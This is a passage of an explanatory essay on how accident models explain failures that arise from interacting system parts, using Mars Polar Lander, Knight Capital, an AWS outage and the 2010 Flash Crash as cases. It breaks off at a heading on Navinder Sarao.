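# How accident models explain AI failures that arise from interacting parts

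## Linear, epidemiological and systemic accident models

An accident model is a general account of how accidents happen. Safety engineers and investigators rely on one, often without naming it, when they decide what to examine and what to change after a loss. These models were developed for factories, aircraft, chemical plants and hospitals. They matter for automated and AI systems because such systems can cause harm even when no part is broken. Several programs can each work as designed and together produce a result that nobody wanted.

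An investigator's findings depend partly on the accident model they use. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) argues that a model filters both the data people collect and the factors they name as causes. *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems* (Qureshi, 2008) sorts the models into three families: linear (which it calls "sequential"), epidemiological and systemic.

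### Dominoes and event chains

In a linear model, each event leads to the next, and the investigator traces them back to a first or root cause. In the best-known version, from the 1930s, the workplace injury researcher Herbert Heinrich pictured an accident as five falling dominoes. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) lists them as social environment and ancestry, fault of the person, unsafe act or condition, accident, and injury. Removing any one domino prevents the injury. Most of the dominoes and most of the remedies concerned the worker.

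Engineers also model accidents as a chain of events, but without the psychology. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of a tank in the *STPA Handbook*. Moisture gets in and corrodes the metal, the corrosion weakens it, and at a certain operating pressure the tank ruptures and throws out fragments that damage equipment or injure people. Engineers can intervene at any link by keeping the moisture out, building the wall thicker than necessary, or putting a barrier between the tank and the people. If they can estimate how likely each event is, they can also calculate how likely the whole chain is. This approach suits tanks, and Leveson grants that event chains work well where physical parts fail in relatively simple systems.

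A chain of events has no natural beginning. In 1995, the pilot of an American Airlines jet approaching Cali, Colombia, asked for clearance to use the approach named after the Rozo radio beacon. The pilot then typed R into the flight computer, where R stood for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes those two events, but Leveson lists seven explanations of the link between them. These include that the pilot did not check what the new course would do, that the printed chart used R for Rozo and the computer did not, that the airline had not warned crews about duplicate identifiers, and that no worldwide standard governed navigation databases. Any one of the seven completes the chain, and each calls for a different repair.

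Where investigators stop tracing the causes of an accident depends more on the investigators than on the accident. *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, a companion paper by Leveson, gives several reasons for stopping at a particular event: it is of a familiar kind, it departs from a standard, it is the first event, working backwards, that someone knows how to fix, or it is politically acceptable.

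### The Swiss cheese model

Epidemiological models take their name from a comparison with disease. Qureshi describes an accident in these models as the outcome of several factors, some visible and some latent, that happen to coincide in time and place. The standard example is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares an organisation's layers of defence to slices of cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

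The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are errors and other unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system. Latent conditions are older weaknesses further back in the system, such as a flaw in the equipment's design, a shortage of staff or a gap in training. If a nurse gives the wrong drug, that is an active failure. The latent conditions might be that two drugs come in nearly identical boxes and that the ward has too few nurses. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues describe four levels in Reason's theory, with unsafe acts at the bottom and, above them, the preconditions for those acts, supervision and organisational influence. Latent conditions usually deserve attention first, because one gap in training can cause many different mistakes.

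Epidemiological models are worth separating from linear ones because the two can lead to different recommendations. Wong and Pawlicki point out that the domino model keeps an inquiry on the front-line worker, while the Swiss cheese model directs it to management, a large difference for anyone who has to write recommendations. Not everyone accepts the separation. Leveson and Thomas regard the two models as essentially equivalent, and Wong and Pawlicki themselves class both as chain-of-event models because the hazard still travels in a line, which seems right as a description of their structure.

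The natural remedy in this family of models is to close holes or add slices, but an added slice can fail for the same reason as the existing ones. Wong and Pawlicki imagine a radiotherapy clinic in which a second physicist checks every treatment plan. If the clinic is overloaded, both physicists are short of time and may miss the same item. The first barrier can also keep decaying over time, because when a back-up catches an error, people rarely notice that the first barrier let it through.

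### STAMP and accidents as a problem of control

A systemic model locates the source of harm in the interactions and control relations of a whole system, whether or not a part failed. It relies on the idea of emergence, which is that a whole can have properties that none of its parts has. Leveson gives the example of an apple's shape, which the apple's cells eventually explain although no single cell has it. She argues that safety is also an emergent property. An engineer can test a valve by itself to establish its reliability, meaning the probability that it will do what its specification requires, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it.

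Leveson's own model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats accidents as inadequate control of a system's behaviour. A safety constraint is a condition that the system must keep to, for instance that aircraft stay a minimum distance apart. A controller is whoever or whatever enforces the constraint, such as a pilot, a program, a company's management or a regulator. The controller acts on the process below it through control actions (commands, rules, budgets) and receives feedback about the state of the process. It uses this feedback to maintain a process model, its picture of that state, which may be a single number for a thermostat but is enormous for air traffic control. Controllers also control other controllers, so a full diagram of an airline's safety runs from the brakes up to the legislature.

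Control can then be inadequate in four ways, which Leveson and Thomas illustrate with the automatic brakes of an airliner:

- A needed action is not given: the brakes stay off as the aircraft rolls down the runway after landing.
- An unsafe action is given: the brakes come on during a normal take-off.
- The action comes too early or too late: the brakes come on well after touchdown.
- The action stops too soon or lasts too long: the brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

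Leveson and Thomas claim that a control action can be unsafe in only four ways. They count braking too weakly, or harder on one side, as a form of giving an unsafe action. A command to brake is right on landing but dangerous on take-off, so judging a control action requires knowing the circumstances in which the controller gave it.

Bad control actions often result from a process model that doesn't match the facts. If software has no information that an aircraft is on the ground, for example, it may raise the landing gear. An investigator using STAMP therefore asks what information each controller had and why its action looked reasonable given that information. The procedure for doing this after an accident is CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, CAST records each component's safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions,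 the reasons for them in context, and the flaws in its process model. Analysts use a related procedure, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), to look for hazards before an accident happens. Both procedures also cover broken parts, and Leveson and Thomas regard the chain of failures as a special case within STAMP.

Feedback can also mean a positive feedback loop, in which a change has effects that enlarge the original change. Dobbe (2022) describes an example in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, which applies Leveson's ideas to AI. Police make more arrests in neighbourhoods that they already patrol heavily. If a crime-prediction model then learns from those arrests, it can direct still more patrols to the same neighbourhoods. Correcting the model's mathematics does not break the loop, because the loop also depends on what the police do.

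Another systemic approach is safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which traces how ordinary variation in several activities combines to produce an unwanted outcome. The review *An analysis of systemic incident investigation methodologies* explains that FRAM users map the functions a piece of work requires and the connections between them.

### Perrow's two conditions

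In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents arising from interacting parts are bound to happen in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that the parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily follow. Tight coupling means that the links between parts leave little time or slack for anyone to intervene. If unforeseen interactions unfold slowly, somebody can usually step in, and if a tightly coupled system is simple, people can see what is coming and prepare for it. Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal" because one should expect them from the way the system is built, however rarely they happen. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) summarises the theory as holding that accidents are unwanted but inevitable.

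Perrow's view is more pessimistic than Leveson's, though she borrows both of his terms. In his theory, extra safeguards may make a system less safe, because each adds a part that can interact with the others. Leveson gives the example of an experimental aircraft, flight-tested by NASA, that carried two versions of its control software to protect against software errors. Every software problem found in the tests came from the system that managed the duplication, while the control software itself worked perfectly. She concludes that engineers must identify which interactions to forbid and design the system to prevent them. Perrow would advise simplifying the system or loosening its coupling, and doing without it in the worst cases.

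### One shortage, investigated three ways

An invented case shows how much the choice of accident model matters. Ten pharmacies buy an antibiotic from one wholesaler. Each sells ten packs a day and keeps ten more in reserve, and the wholesaler receives a hundred packs every morning. Nine pharmacies use a program that calculates how many packs they lack and scales up the order if the previous one arrived incomplete. At the tenth, in a village, the pharmacist types in exactly what she lacks. When orders exceed stock, the wholesaler's program fills the same fraction of every order.

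On Monday snow closes a road. Only fifty packs reach the wholesaler, and each shop gets five. The wholesaler's computer sends every shop a message offering emergency supplies by telephone, but the village pharmacist does not open it. On Tuesday the usual hundred packs arrive. Each shop now lacks fifteen. The village orders fifteen, but the ordering programs at the other nine shops order thirty each because only half of Monday's order came. The wholesaler's program fills about 35 per cent of each order, out of a total of 285 packs, so the village gets five. On Wednesday the orders come to nearly four hundred packs and the village gets five again. Its reserve is gone, and five customers leave without their medicine. The other nine shops never run out, and both programs meet their specifications throughout. If the wholesaler had split each day's packs evenly, no shop would have run out.

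An investigator using a linear model collects delivery notes and assembles a timeline: snow, half a load, rationing, an unread message, an empty shelf. The remedy is to instruct the pharmacist if the investigator traces the cause to the message, or to add a second delivery route if they trace it to the snow. Either remedy might have helped those five customers, but neither addresses the orders, which kept growing after the road reopened.

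Using the Swiss cheese model, the same investigator lists the defences and asks what had weakened them, now counting interviews and budgets as evidence. Perhaps the wholesaler gave up its own reserve last year to save on storage, and perhaps the pharmacist works alone and gets forty automatic messages a day. The investigator would recommend restoring the reserve and marking urgent messages. A reserve of fifty packs would have prevented the whole episode. In a longer shortage, however, the programs would have behaved the same way, and orders would have begun to climb on the day the reserve ran out.

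A STAMP analysis starts from a constraint, such as that no shop may run out while the others still hold stock. The investigator then examines the rules inside both programs and compares the orders of all ten shops, evidence that nobody could reconstruct from the village's records. The investigator finds a positive feedback loop in which larger orders lead the wholesaler to fill a smaller fraction of each, which makes the next orders larger. The process model of the wholesaler's program includes the size of each order but not the shops' stock, so the program treats an inflated order as a greater need. Dividing the packs by order size was an unsafe action, and nobody took the needed action of limiting orders, probably because nobody was responsible for it. The investigator would recommend dividing scarce packs according to past sales and giving someone at the wholesaler the authority to cap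 orders. This analysis goes deeper than the other two reports, but it took far more data. Fair rationing also produces no antibiotics if the road stays shut for a month, so a sensible wholesaler would want the reserve as well.

Perrow would not have called this a normal accident. The two programs interacted in a way that neither designer had planned, but a night passed between rounds of orders, and a single telephone call could have corrected the problem. If the programs had placed orders every second, the same rules would have produced the same escalation before anyone had read the first figure.

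## Accidents in which a part failed and accidents in which none did

In the pharmacy case both programs met their specifications, and customers still went without medicine. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) calls this a component interaction accident, in which every part meets its specification and the harm comes from the way the parts affect one another. In a component failure accident, at least one part does not meet its specification. The parts can be people and organisations as well as machines and programs. Leveson believes interaction accidents are becoming more common because designers can no longer foresee or test every way the parts of a modern system may affect one another.

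The distinction depends on a narrow engineering sense of "failure". A part fails if it does not perform its intended function, as defined by its requirements. When a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in so short a distance. Leveson accepts the awkward consequence that a part cannot fail, whatever it does, if nobody has stated or assumed any requirements for it.

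### Reliability and safety

Leveson argues that reliability and safety are different properties, though engineers often assume that a system is safe if its parts seldom fail. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that makes its product on schedule while leaking poison into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe.

Operators who depart from the written procedure are unreliable in the engineer's sense, but they sometimes prevent an accident when the procedure doesn't fit the situation. Operators have also caused accidents by following their instructions exactly. Leveson's example is Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979. Equipment can also be unreliable but safe. A railway signal that turns red whenever its cable breaks will delay trains, but it won't cause a collision.

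Greater reliability can make a system less safe. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse.

### Mars Polar Lander

The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA mission managed by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. It sent no data during its descent, so investigators had to work from designs, documents and ground tests. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the descent engines probably shut down too early.

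The lander was to descend first on a parachute and then on its engines. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the craft might tip over. Each of the three legs therefore carried a magnetic sensor, which the software read a hundred times a second. The software treated two consecutive contact readings from any one leg as a landing.

The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute. The movement made the sensors give a brief false signal of contact. In ground tests this signal typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds, often long enough to cover two readings. The software stored the result as a touchdown. When the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres, the software became able to stop the engines. It first checked for any sensor stuck on "contact" so that it could ignore it, but the legs had stopped moving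 long before and all three sensors now gave correct readings. The software had not cleared the stored touchdown, so it shut off the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

The engineers had a reason for each of these arrangements. They knew about the false signals and regarded them as normal. The software began reading the sensors minutes before it needed them because continuous reading kept the processor load steady, and sudden jumps in load had caused trouble on other missions. A signal from a single leg could stop the engines because the lander might come down at an angle, or one sensor might be dead. This also meant that a false signal from any of the three legs could stop them too early.

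The project nearly discovered the problem several times. In June 1997 a test of the legs showed the false signal. Two weeks later the software team reviewed its code line by line, but the sensor engineer did not attend. A year later engineers unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but technicians had wired the sensors wrongly because of a mistake in a drawing. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than fifty experts listed a premature touchdown signal among the ways the mission might fail, but the manufacturer's description of the software reassured them. The flaw showed up on the lander intended for 2001, when a test engineer pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and saw the engine command switch off anyway.

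This explanation is only probable. In *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, Casani (2000), who chaired the board, spoke of "compelling evidence" for the early shutdown but said that without flight data the board could not exclude other causes.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, two years after the Flash Crash, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through orders it never meant to send. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

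Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally used a counter to stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight's staff wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. The new code was supposed to replace the old on all eight of the router's servers, but a technician missed one, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

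When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no instruction to stop. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. By the end, Knight held an unwanted position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

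This was a component failure accident, because the eighth server was supposed to run the new code and did not. An investigator can see what a working server would have done by looking at the other seven, which were processing the same kind of order at the same time.

A search for the broken part would miss several other weaknesses in the case. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alarms. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The Swiss cheese model fits these weaknesses well. The SEC (2013) punished Knight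 for them in its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' risk controls, which Knight settled for $12 million.

The damage also spread beyond the part that failed. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over ten per cent, and other investors traded at prices they would not otherwise have got. Whether an accident began with a failed part is therefore a separate question from how far its effects spread through interactions.

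### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, many of Amazon's cloud computing services in northern Virginia began to fail, and they took more than fourteen hours to recover. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the failure began in the automation that maintains network addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services rely. To use DynamoDB, a program looks up the database's name in a directory, the Domain Name System, and receives the addresses of machines that can respond. The set of machines changes constantly, so Amazon uses software to update the addresses.

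A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, in effect a list of current addresses. A second program, the Enactor, enters the plan in the directory. Amazon runs three Enactors independently in separate locations so that updates continue if one stops. Before an Enactor starts entering a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. After it finishes, it has any plans much older than the one it just entered deleted.

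That night one Enactor was delayed unusually long partway through its work. Meanwhile the Planner issued many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them to every address. The first Enactor then reached the database's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one, relying on a check that had been correct at the start but was now out of date. At about the same time, the second Enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan because it was many generations behind. That plan had just come into use, so deleting it removed the database's addresses from the directory. The deletion also left the records in a state where no Enactor could apply another plan, and engineers had to repair them by hand.

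Amazon's engineers had restored the directory by 2:25 in the morning, but other services did not recover with it. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers must use the database to renew a lease on each server every few minutes, and many leases ran out during the outage. When the database returned, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out, and each one went back into the queue and added to the load. The engineers broke this positive feedback loop by restricting new work and restarting machines. Later in the morning, a health-checking system took working equipment out of service because it had tested new machines before their network settings arrived.

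AWS attributes the outage to a "latent race condition". A race condition is a flaw that makes a result depend on which of two processes finishes first. The company also uses the phrases "latent defect" and "root cause", which are terms for component failure, although its account of that night mostly describes timing between programs.

### Was a part always at fault?

Amazon's wording raises a difficulty for the whole distinction, since any interaction accident may be a component failure described generously. The Mars case fits this view. Engineers fixed the problem on the later lander with one line of code that reset the stored touchdown signal. Route Fifty's headline, *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000), attributed the loss to the absence of that line, and the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* reported a "software flaw". Casani testified that the software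 "was not properly implemented". Leveson writes that "system design errors" lie behind interaction accidents, and the lecture slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* trace most software-related accidents to flawed requirements. After any accident, somebody can write down the requirement that would have prevented it, and if the lack of that requirement counts as a faulty part, every interaction accident becomes a component failure.

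The project's documents strengthen this objection. The requirements for the lander as a whole prohibited the software from using the sensor data until the craft was within 12 metres of the ground, a limit later changed to 40. Engineers left this requirement out when they used that list to write the software's specification. The software therefore met its own specification but violated the lander's requirements. Leveson and Casani disagree less than they seem to, because they judge the software against different documents.

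Even so, testing each part alone against its own specification would not have revealed the fault. The sensors, tested by themselves, gave the brief signal that their engineers expected. The software passed when testers simulated a sensor permanently stuck on "contact", because it ignored that sensor and waited for a true landing. The problem appeared only when a contact signal came early and then stopped, and testers working from the software's specification had no reason to try that. The review board correctly observed that testing the software by itself would have caught the error if the specification had required protection against the false signal. But that requirement concerned the relation between two parts, and to write it somebody first had to know how the legs behaved.

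A case in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Week 2 Class Notes* is harder to redescribe, because no sentence was lost between documents. A US Navy pilot who was ferrying missiles carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft ahead and firing a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target. Unknown to everyone involved, the weapons software had a rule to fire a better-placed missile if the selected one was badly placed, and the missile it fired was live. The rule is arguably a design flaw, but only when an aircraft carries both live and dummy missiles and its pilot aims at a friendly aircraft.

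The reply shows that NASA would still have lost the lander if it had fitted the most dependable sensors available or had the software rewritten flawlessly to the same specification. This is narrower than the claim that nobody made a mistake, but more useful in practice. Somebody did leave a sentence out of the lander's software specification, and an investigator who counts drafting specifications as part of the system can say that this part failed.

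### A working test

That suggests two questions to ask about the later cases. Did each part meet its own specification? Would replacing a part with a perfect copy, meaning one that meets the same specification without defects rather than one with an improved design, have prevented the harm? If every part met its specification and no perfect copy would have helped, the accident was a component interaction accident. If a part did not meet its specification and a perfect copy would have prevented the harm, it was a component failure accident. If the two answers conflict, the case is mixed, and it is better to say so than to force it into either class.

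The test works only if the investigator decides beforehand what counts as a part. The verdict on the Mars lander, for example, changes if drafting the specifications counts as one. In the later cases, the parts are the programs, devices, people and firms that act while the system runs. The investigator must also use the specification that existed at the time, since anyone can write a better one afterwards. If nobody wrote one, the investigator has to use the makers' stated purpose instead, which makes the verdict weaker.

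The test does not settle whether the Amazon outage was an interaction accident. A perfect copy of an Enactor would have made the same single check, and Amazon was already running three Enactors. Testing one Enactor alone would not have revealed the problem, because there would have been no other Enactor to overtake it. Both points suggest an interaction accident. But AWS says it designed the updates to stay consistent "even when multiple DNS Enactors attempt to update it concurrently", and that night they did not. The Enactor therefore failed if its specification included that promise, but complied if the specification required only a check at the start. AWS also does not explain the unusual delays. If a defective machine caused them, a sound replacement would have prevented the outage that night, but the race condition would have remained.

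The outage looks more like an interaction accident, and some of Amazon's remedies fit that reading. The company switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It said it would fix the race condition and add protection against wrong plans before restarting them. It also planned to limit how much capacity one of its load balancers could remove when health checks failed. Load balancers spread traffic across machines, and such a limit would help even when every health check worked as designed.

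## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. A few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The official investigators reported no fault comparable to the one behind Knight Capital's losses two years later, which began on a server running the wrong code.

Those investigators were staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the SEC. Their joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), came out that September, though the commissions expressed no view on it. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the report's executive summary, which gives the main events in New York time, some to the second.

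### The market for E-Mini futures

The crash began in a futures market. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The E-Mini contract follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, and buyers and sellers settle it in cash. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that afternoon. An investor who owns shares and fears a fall can sell E-Minis as a hedge, because a gain on the futures would offset the loss on the shares.

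All E-Mini contracts trade on one electronic system, owned by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The system keeps an order book, a list of unfilled buy and sell orders. Suppose the best buy orders are for 200 contracts at 1,080 points and 300 contracts at 1,079.75. Someone who sells 400 contracts at once gets 1,080 for half of them and 1,079.75 for the rest, and the best remaining buy price falls to 1,079.75.

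A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much, which requires plenty of orders in the order book. Market makers supply many of these orders by offering both to buy and to sell throughout the day, and they earn the small difference between the two prices. Some market makers in the American share markets have a duty to keep quoting prices, but nobody has that duty in the E-Mini market.

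Liquidity was already falling before the crash. Investors were worried about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index had lost about 2.5 per cent. The value of buy orders in the E-Mini book had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

### An order for 75,000 contracts

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The regulators' staff did not name the company, but a New York Times article quoted in *Flash Crash report released* names Waddell & Reed, of Kansas, as the seller and Barclays Capital as the supplier of the selling program. The program was widely used, but Waddell & Reed chose its settings.

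With those settings, the program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take. Tying sales to volume makes some sense because a busy market can usually absorb more than a quiet one, but volume can also be high because the same contracts are changing hands many times without anyone wanting to keep them.

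Only two other one-day sales in the previous twelve months had been as large, and one of them was by the same company. For that earlier sale, the company combined manual trading with several computer programs that took price and time into account as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, whereas the whole sale on 6 May took about twenty minutes.

### The volume loop

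High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts. These firms use computers to buy and sell at great speed, and they seldom hold a large position. As a group they rarely held more than three or four thousand E-Minis. By 2:41 they had accumulated about 3,300, and over the next four minutes they sold about 2,000 of them. In those four minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, more than a third of all trading, and much of this was rapid buying and reselling.

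The selling program counted all trades as volume, including those in which fast traders resold contracts to one another. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sends 900 in the next. If fast traders' reselling then raises volume to 50,000, the program sends 4,500, even though no additional investor wants to own any. Some of those 4,500 go to fast traders, who resell them and raise the volume again. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) called this a "negative feedback loop", but in the engineering sense it is a positive one.

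A simplified calculation shows how the program's selling depends on how often its contracts are resold. Suppose all other trading stays at 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract from the program changes hands *k* times in the minute after the program's rule calls for it. Each minute's volume is then 10,000 plus 0.09 × *k* times the previous minute's volume. If each contract changes hands five times, volume settles at about 18,000 a minute and the program sells about 1,600 a minute. At ten times, volume settles at 100,000 and the program sells 9,000. Once *k* exceeds about eleven, volume keeps growing until the program has nothing left to sell. A 9 per cent target is therefore dangerous unless contracts soon reach someone who will keep them, in which case it is fairly harmless.

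The CFTC and SEC staff found that the program sped up as volume rose, although buyers had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders. They concluded that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity, especially when prices are moving sharply.

### Fifteen seconds and a pause

Between 2:41 and the end of 2:44 the E-Mini lost about 3 per cent. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall to the stock market. They bought the cheaper futures and sold either the matching shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the same index and trades like a share. SPY also fell by about 3 per cent.

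Buy orders then nearly ran out. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The staff called this a "hot-potato" effect. The E-Mini fell a further 1.7 per cent in about fifteen seconds, to its low for the day. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

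At that second a CME safeguard called Stop Logic halted E-Mini trading. CME designed it for cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a chosen level. If many investors have left such orders, each sale can push the price down to the level that sets off the next. Stop Logic halts trading for five seconds when these orders would move the price too far, which for the E-Mini meant more than six index points. During the pause, people can still enter, change or cancel orders. CME then reopens the market with an auction, as it does every day.

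During the five-second pause, more buyers came in and some of the pressure to sell eased. After trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then rose. The mutual fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51.

### Shares at a penny

The E-Mini was already recovering when many individual shares fell furthest. Trading firms had set their share-trading programs to pause after a large price move so that staff could check what was happening. Around 2:45 many of these programs paused at about the same time, and staff at each firm had to decide whether to resume trading. They wondered whether the prices came from bad data. They also worried that the exchanges might later cancel some trades, leaving them with only one side of a position they had meant to balance. Because so many prices were falling together, some feared that a catastrophe had happened that they had not yet heard about.

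Some firms offered worse prices or smaller amounts, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so they could keep up with only some of the shares. Firms that normally fill small investors' orders themselves sent most of them to the exchanges, where falling prices were also triggering stop orders.

The penny prices came from "stub quotes". Market makers were required to quote prices, but could meet this duty by offering to buy at a penny or sell at $100,000, prices at which nobody expected to trade. A market order to sell accepts the best price available, so once every serious buyer had left, it sold at the stub quote.

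Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. But over 98 per cent of the shares traded in those twenty minutes changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, and the main indices closed about 3 per cent down on the day.

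### What the fastest traders did

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, tested whether high-frequency traders behaved differently during the crash, as might be expected if the traders had panicked or their programs had malfunctioned. The study used confidential CME records that identified the buying and selling accounts in every E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May, more than 15,000 accounts in all.

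The researchers sorted accounts by how they traded, because traders in this market have no official labels. An account counted as an intermediary if it bought and sold actively on 3 to 5 May but held little at any moment and at the end of each day. These dates were before the crash, so behaviour during the crash could not affect which accounts counted as intermediaries. The sixteen most active intermediaries were the High Frequency Traders, and the others, about 189 on an average day, were the Market Makers. Fundamental Buyers and Fundamental Sellers ended a day with a net position of at least 15 per cent of what they had traded. Accounts that traded fewer than ten contracts were Small Traders, and the rest were Opportunistic Traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs.

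They then compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in price. High Frequency Traders tended to buy when the price was rising and sell when it was falling. Market Makers did the opposite in the same second, as traditional market making would predict. When prices collapsed on 6 May, the High Frequency Traders' pattern did not change by a statistically significant amount, but the Market Makers' pattern did. The same researchers concluded in an LSE business blog post that high-frequency traders are not simply an electronic version of traditional market makers.

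So programs that had done no visible harm earlier in the week traded the same way during the crash. Their positions were also far too small to stop it. The High Frequency Traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500, while the mutual fund company was selling 75,000. Opportunistic Traders bought most of the contracts that the intermediaries could not absorb.

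Prices and holdings affect each other, and Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim to show which caused which. Their records also leave out orders that never led to a trade. The results do not independently confirm the official account, because the regulators' staff based part of it on an early version of this research.

### Did the large order cause the crash?

CME disputed the official account as soon as it appeared. It argued that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-Mini volume, that market sentiment had been clear well before 2:32, and that the program sold more than half of the contracts while prices were rising.

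The regulators' own figures support the last point. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, or roughly 2,700 a minute. After the pause, it sold the other 40,000 in under six minutes, at about 7,000 a minute, yet the price rose. The speed of the program's selling therefore cannot by itself explain the fall, which also depended on how many buyers there were.

CME's comparison with the day's volume is less convincing, since much of that volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts among themselves. A better comparison is with fundamental traders, who meant to keep their positions. Between 2:32 and 2:45, fundamental sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net and fundamental buyers bought about 50,000, which left a gap of about 30,000. The program accounted for 35,000 of the sales, so without it there would have been no gap if everyone else had acted the same way. That assumption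 is doubtful, because some of the buyers presumably came in only because the price had dropped, but the comparison still makes the order hard to dismiss.

Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never placed orders that would trade immediately, which would mean it waited for buyers instead of pushing the price down to reach them. But Kirilenko and colleagues report that Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen examined the orders and found that half were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price.

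### Broken links between markets

In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the connections between markets. They argue that arbitrage between the E-Mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash. If arbitrageurs stop buying cheap futures, demand for shares no longer helps support the futures price, and a seller has to find a buyer in the futures market alone.

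This seems to contradict the CFTC and SEC staff, whose interviews with trading firms indicated that arbitrageurs were buying E-Minis and selling SPY or shares as prices fell. Both accounts can be true if arbitrage continued on too small a scale, and the staff suggest that arbitrageurs were unable or unwilling to buy enough.

Fragmentation also helps explain the penny trades. Ananth Madhavan found that trading in the exchange-traded funds that fell to stub-quote prices was spread over relatively many venues.

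### Order-flow toxicity

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara believe that the trouble started hours before the large order. A market maker loses money by trading with people who know more about where the price is going, and they call a stream of orders toxic when many of the orders come from such people. Nobody can observe toxicity directly, so the three economists estimate it from the imbalance between buying and selling over successive blocks of equal volume. Their measure was abnormally high in the hours before the crash. On this view, market makers had been losing money and were already pulling back, which would fit the thinning order book.

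Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed the evidence in 2014. They found that the measure peaked after the crash, not before it, and that it mostly reflected trading volume. If they are right, the measure adds little to what the volume already shows. The order book did thin out that afternoon, but worry about Greece could have caused that even if no traders were better informed than the rest.

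### The case against Navinder Sarao

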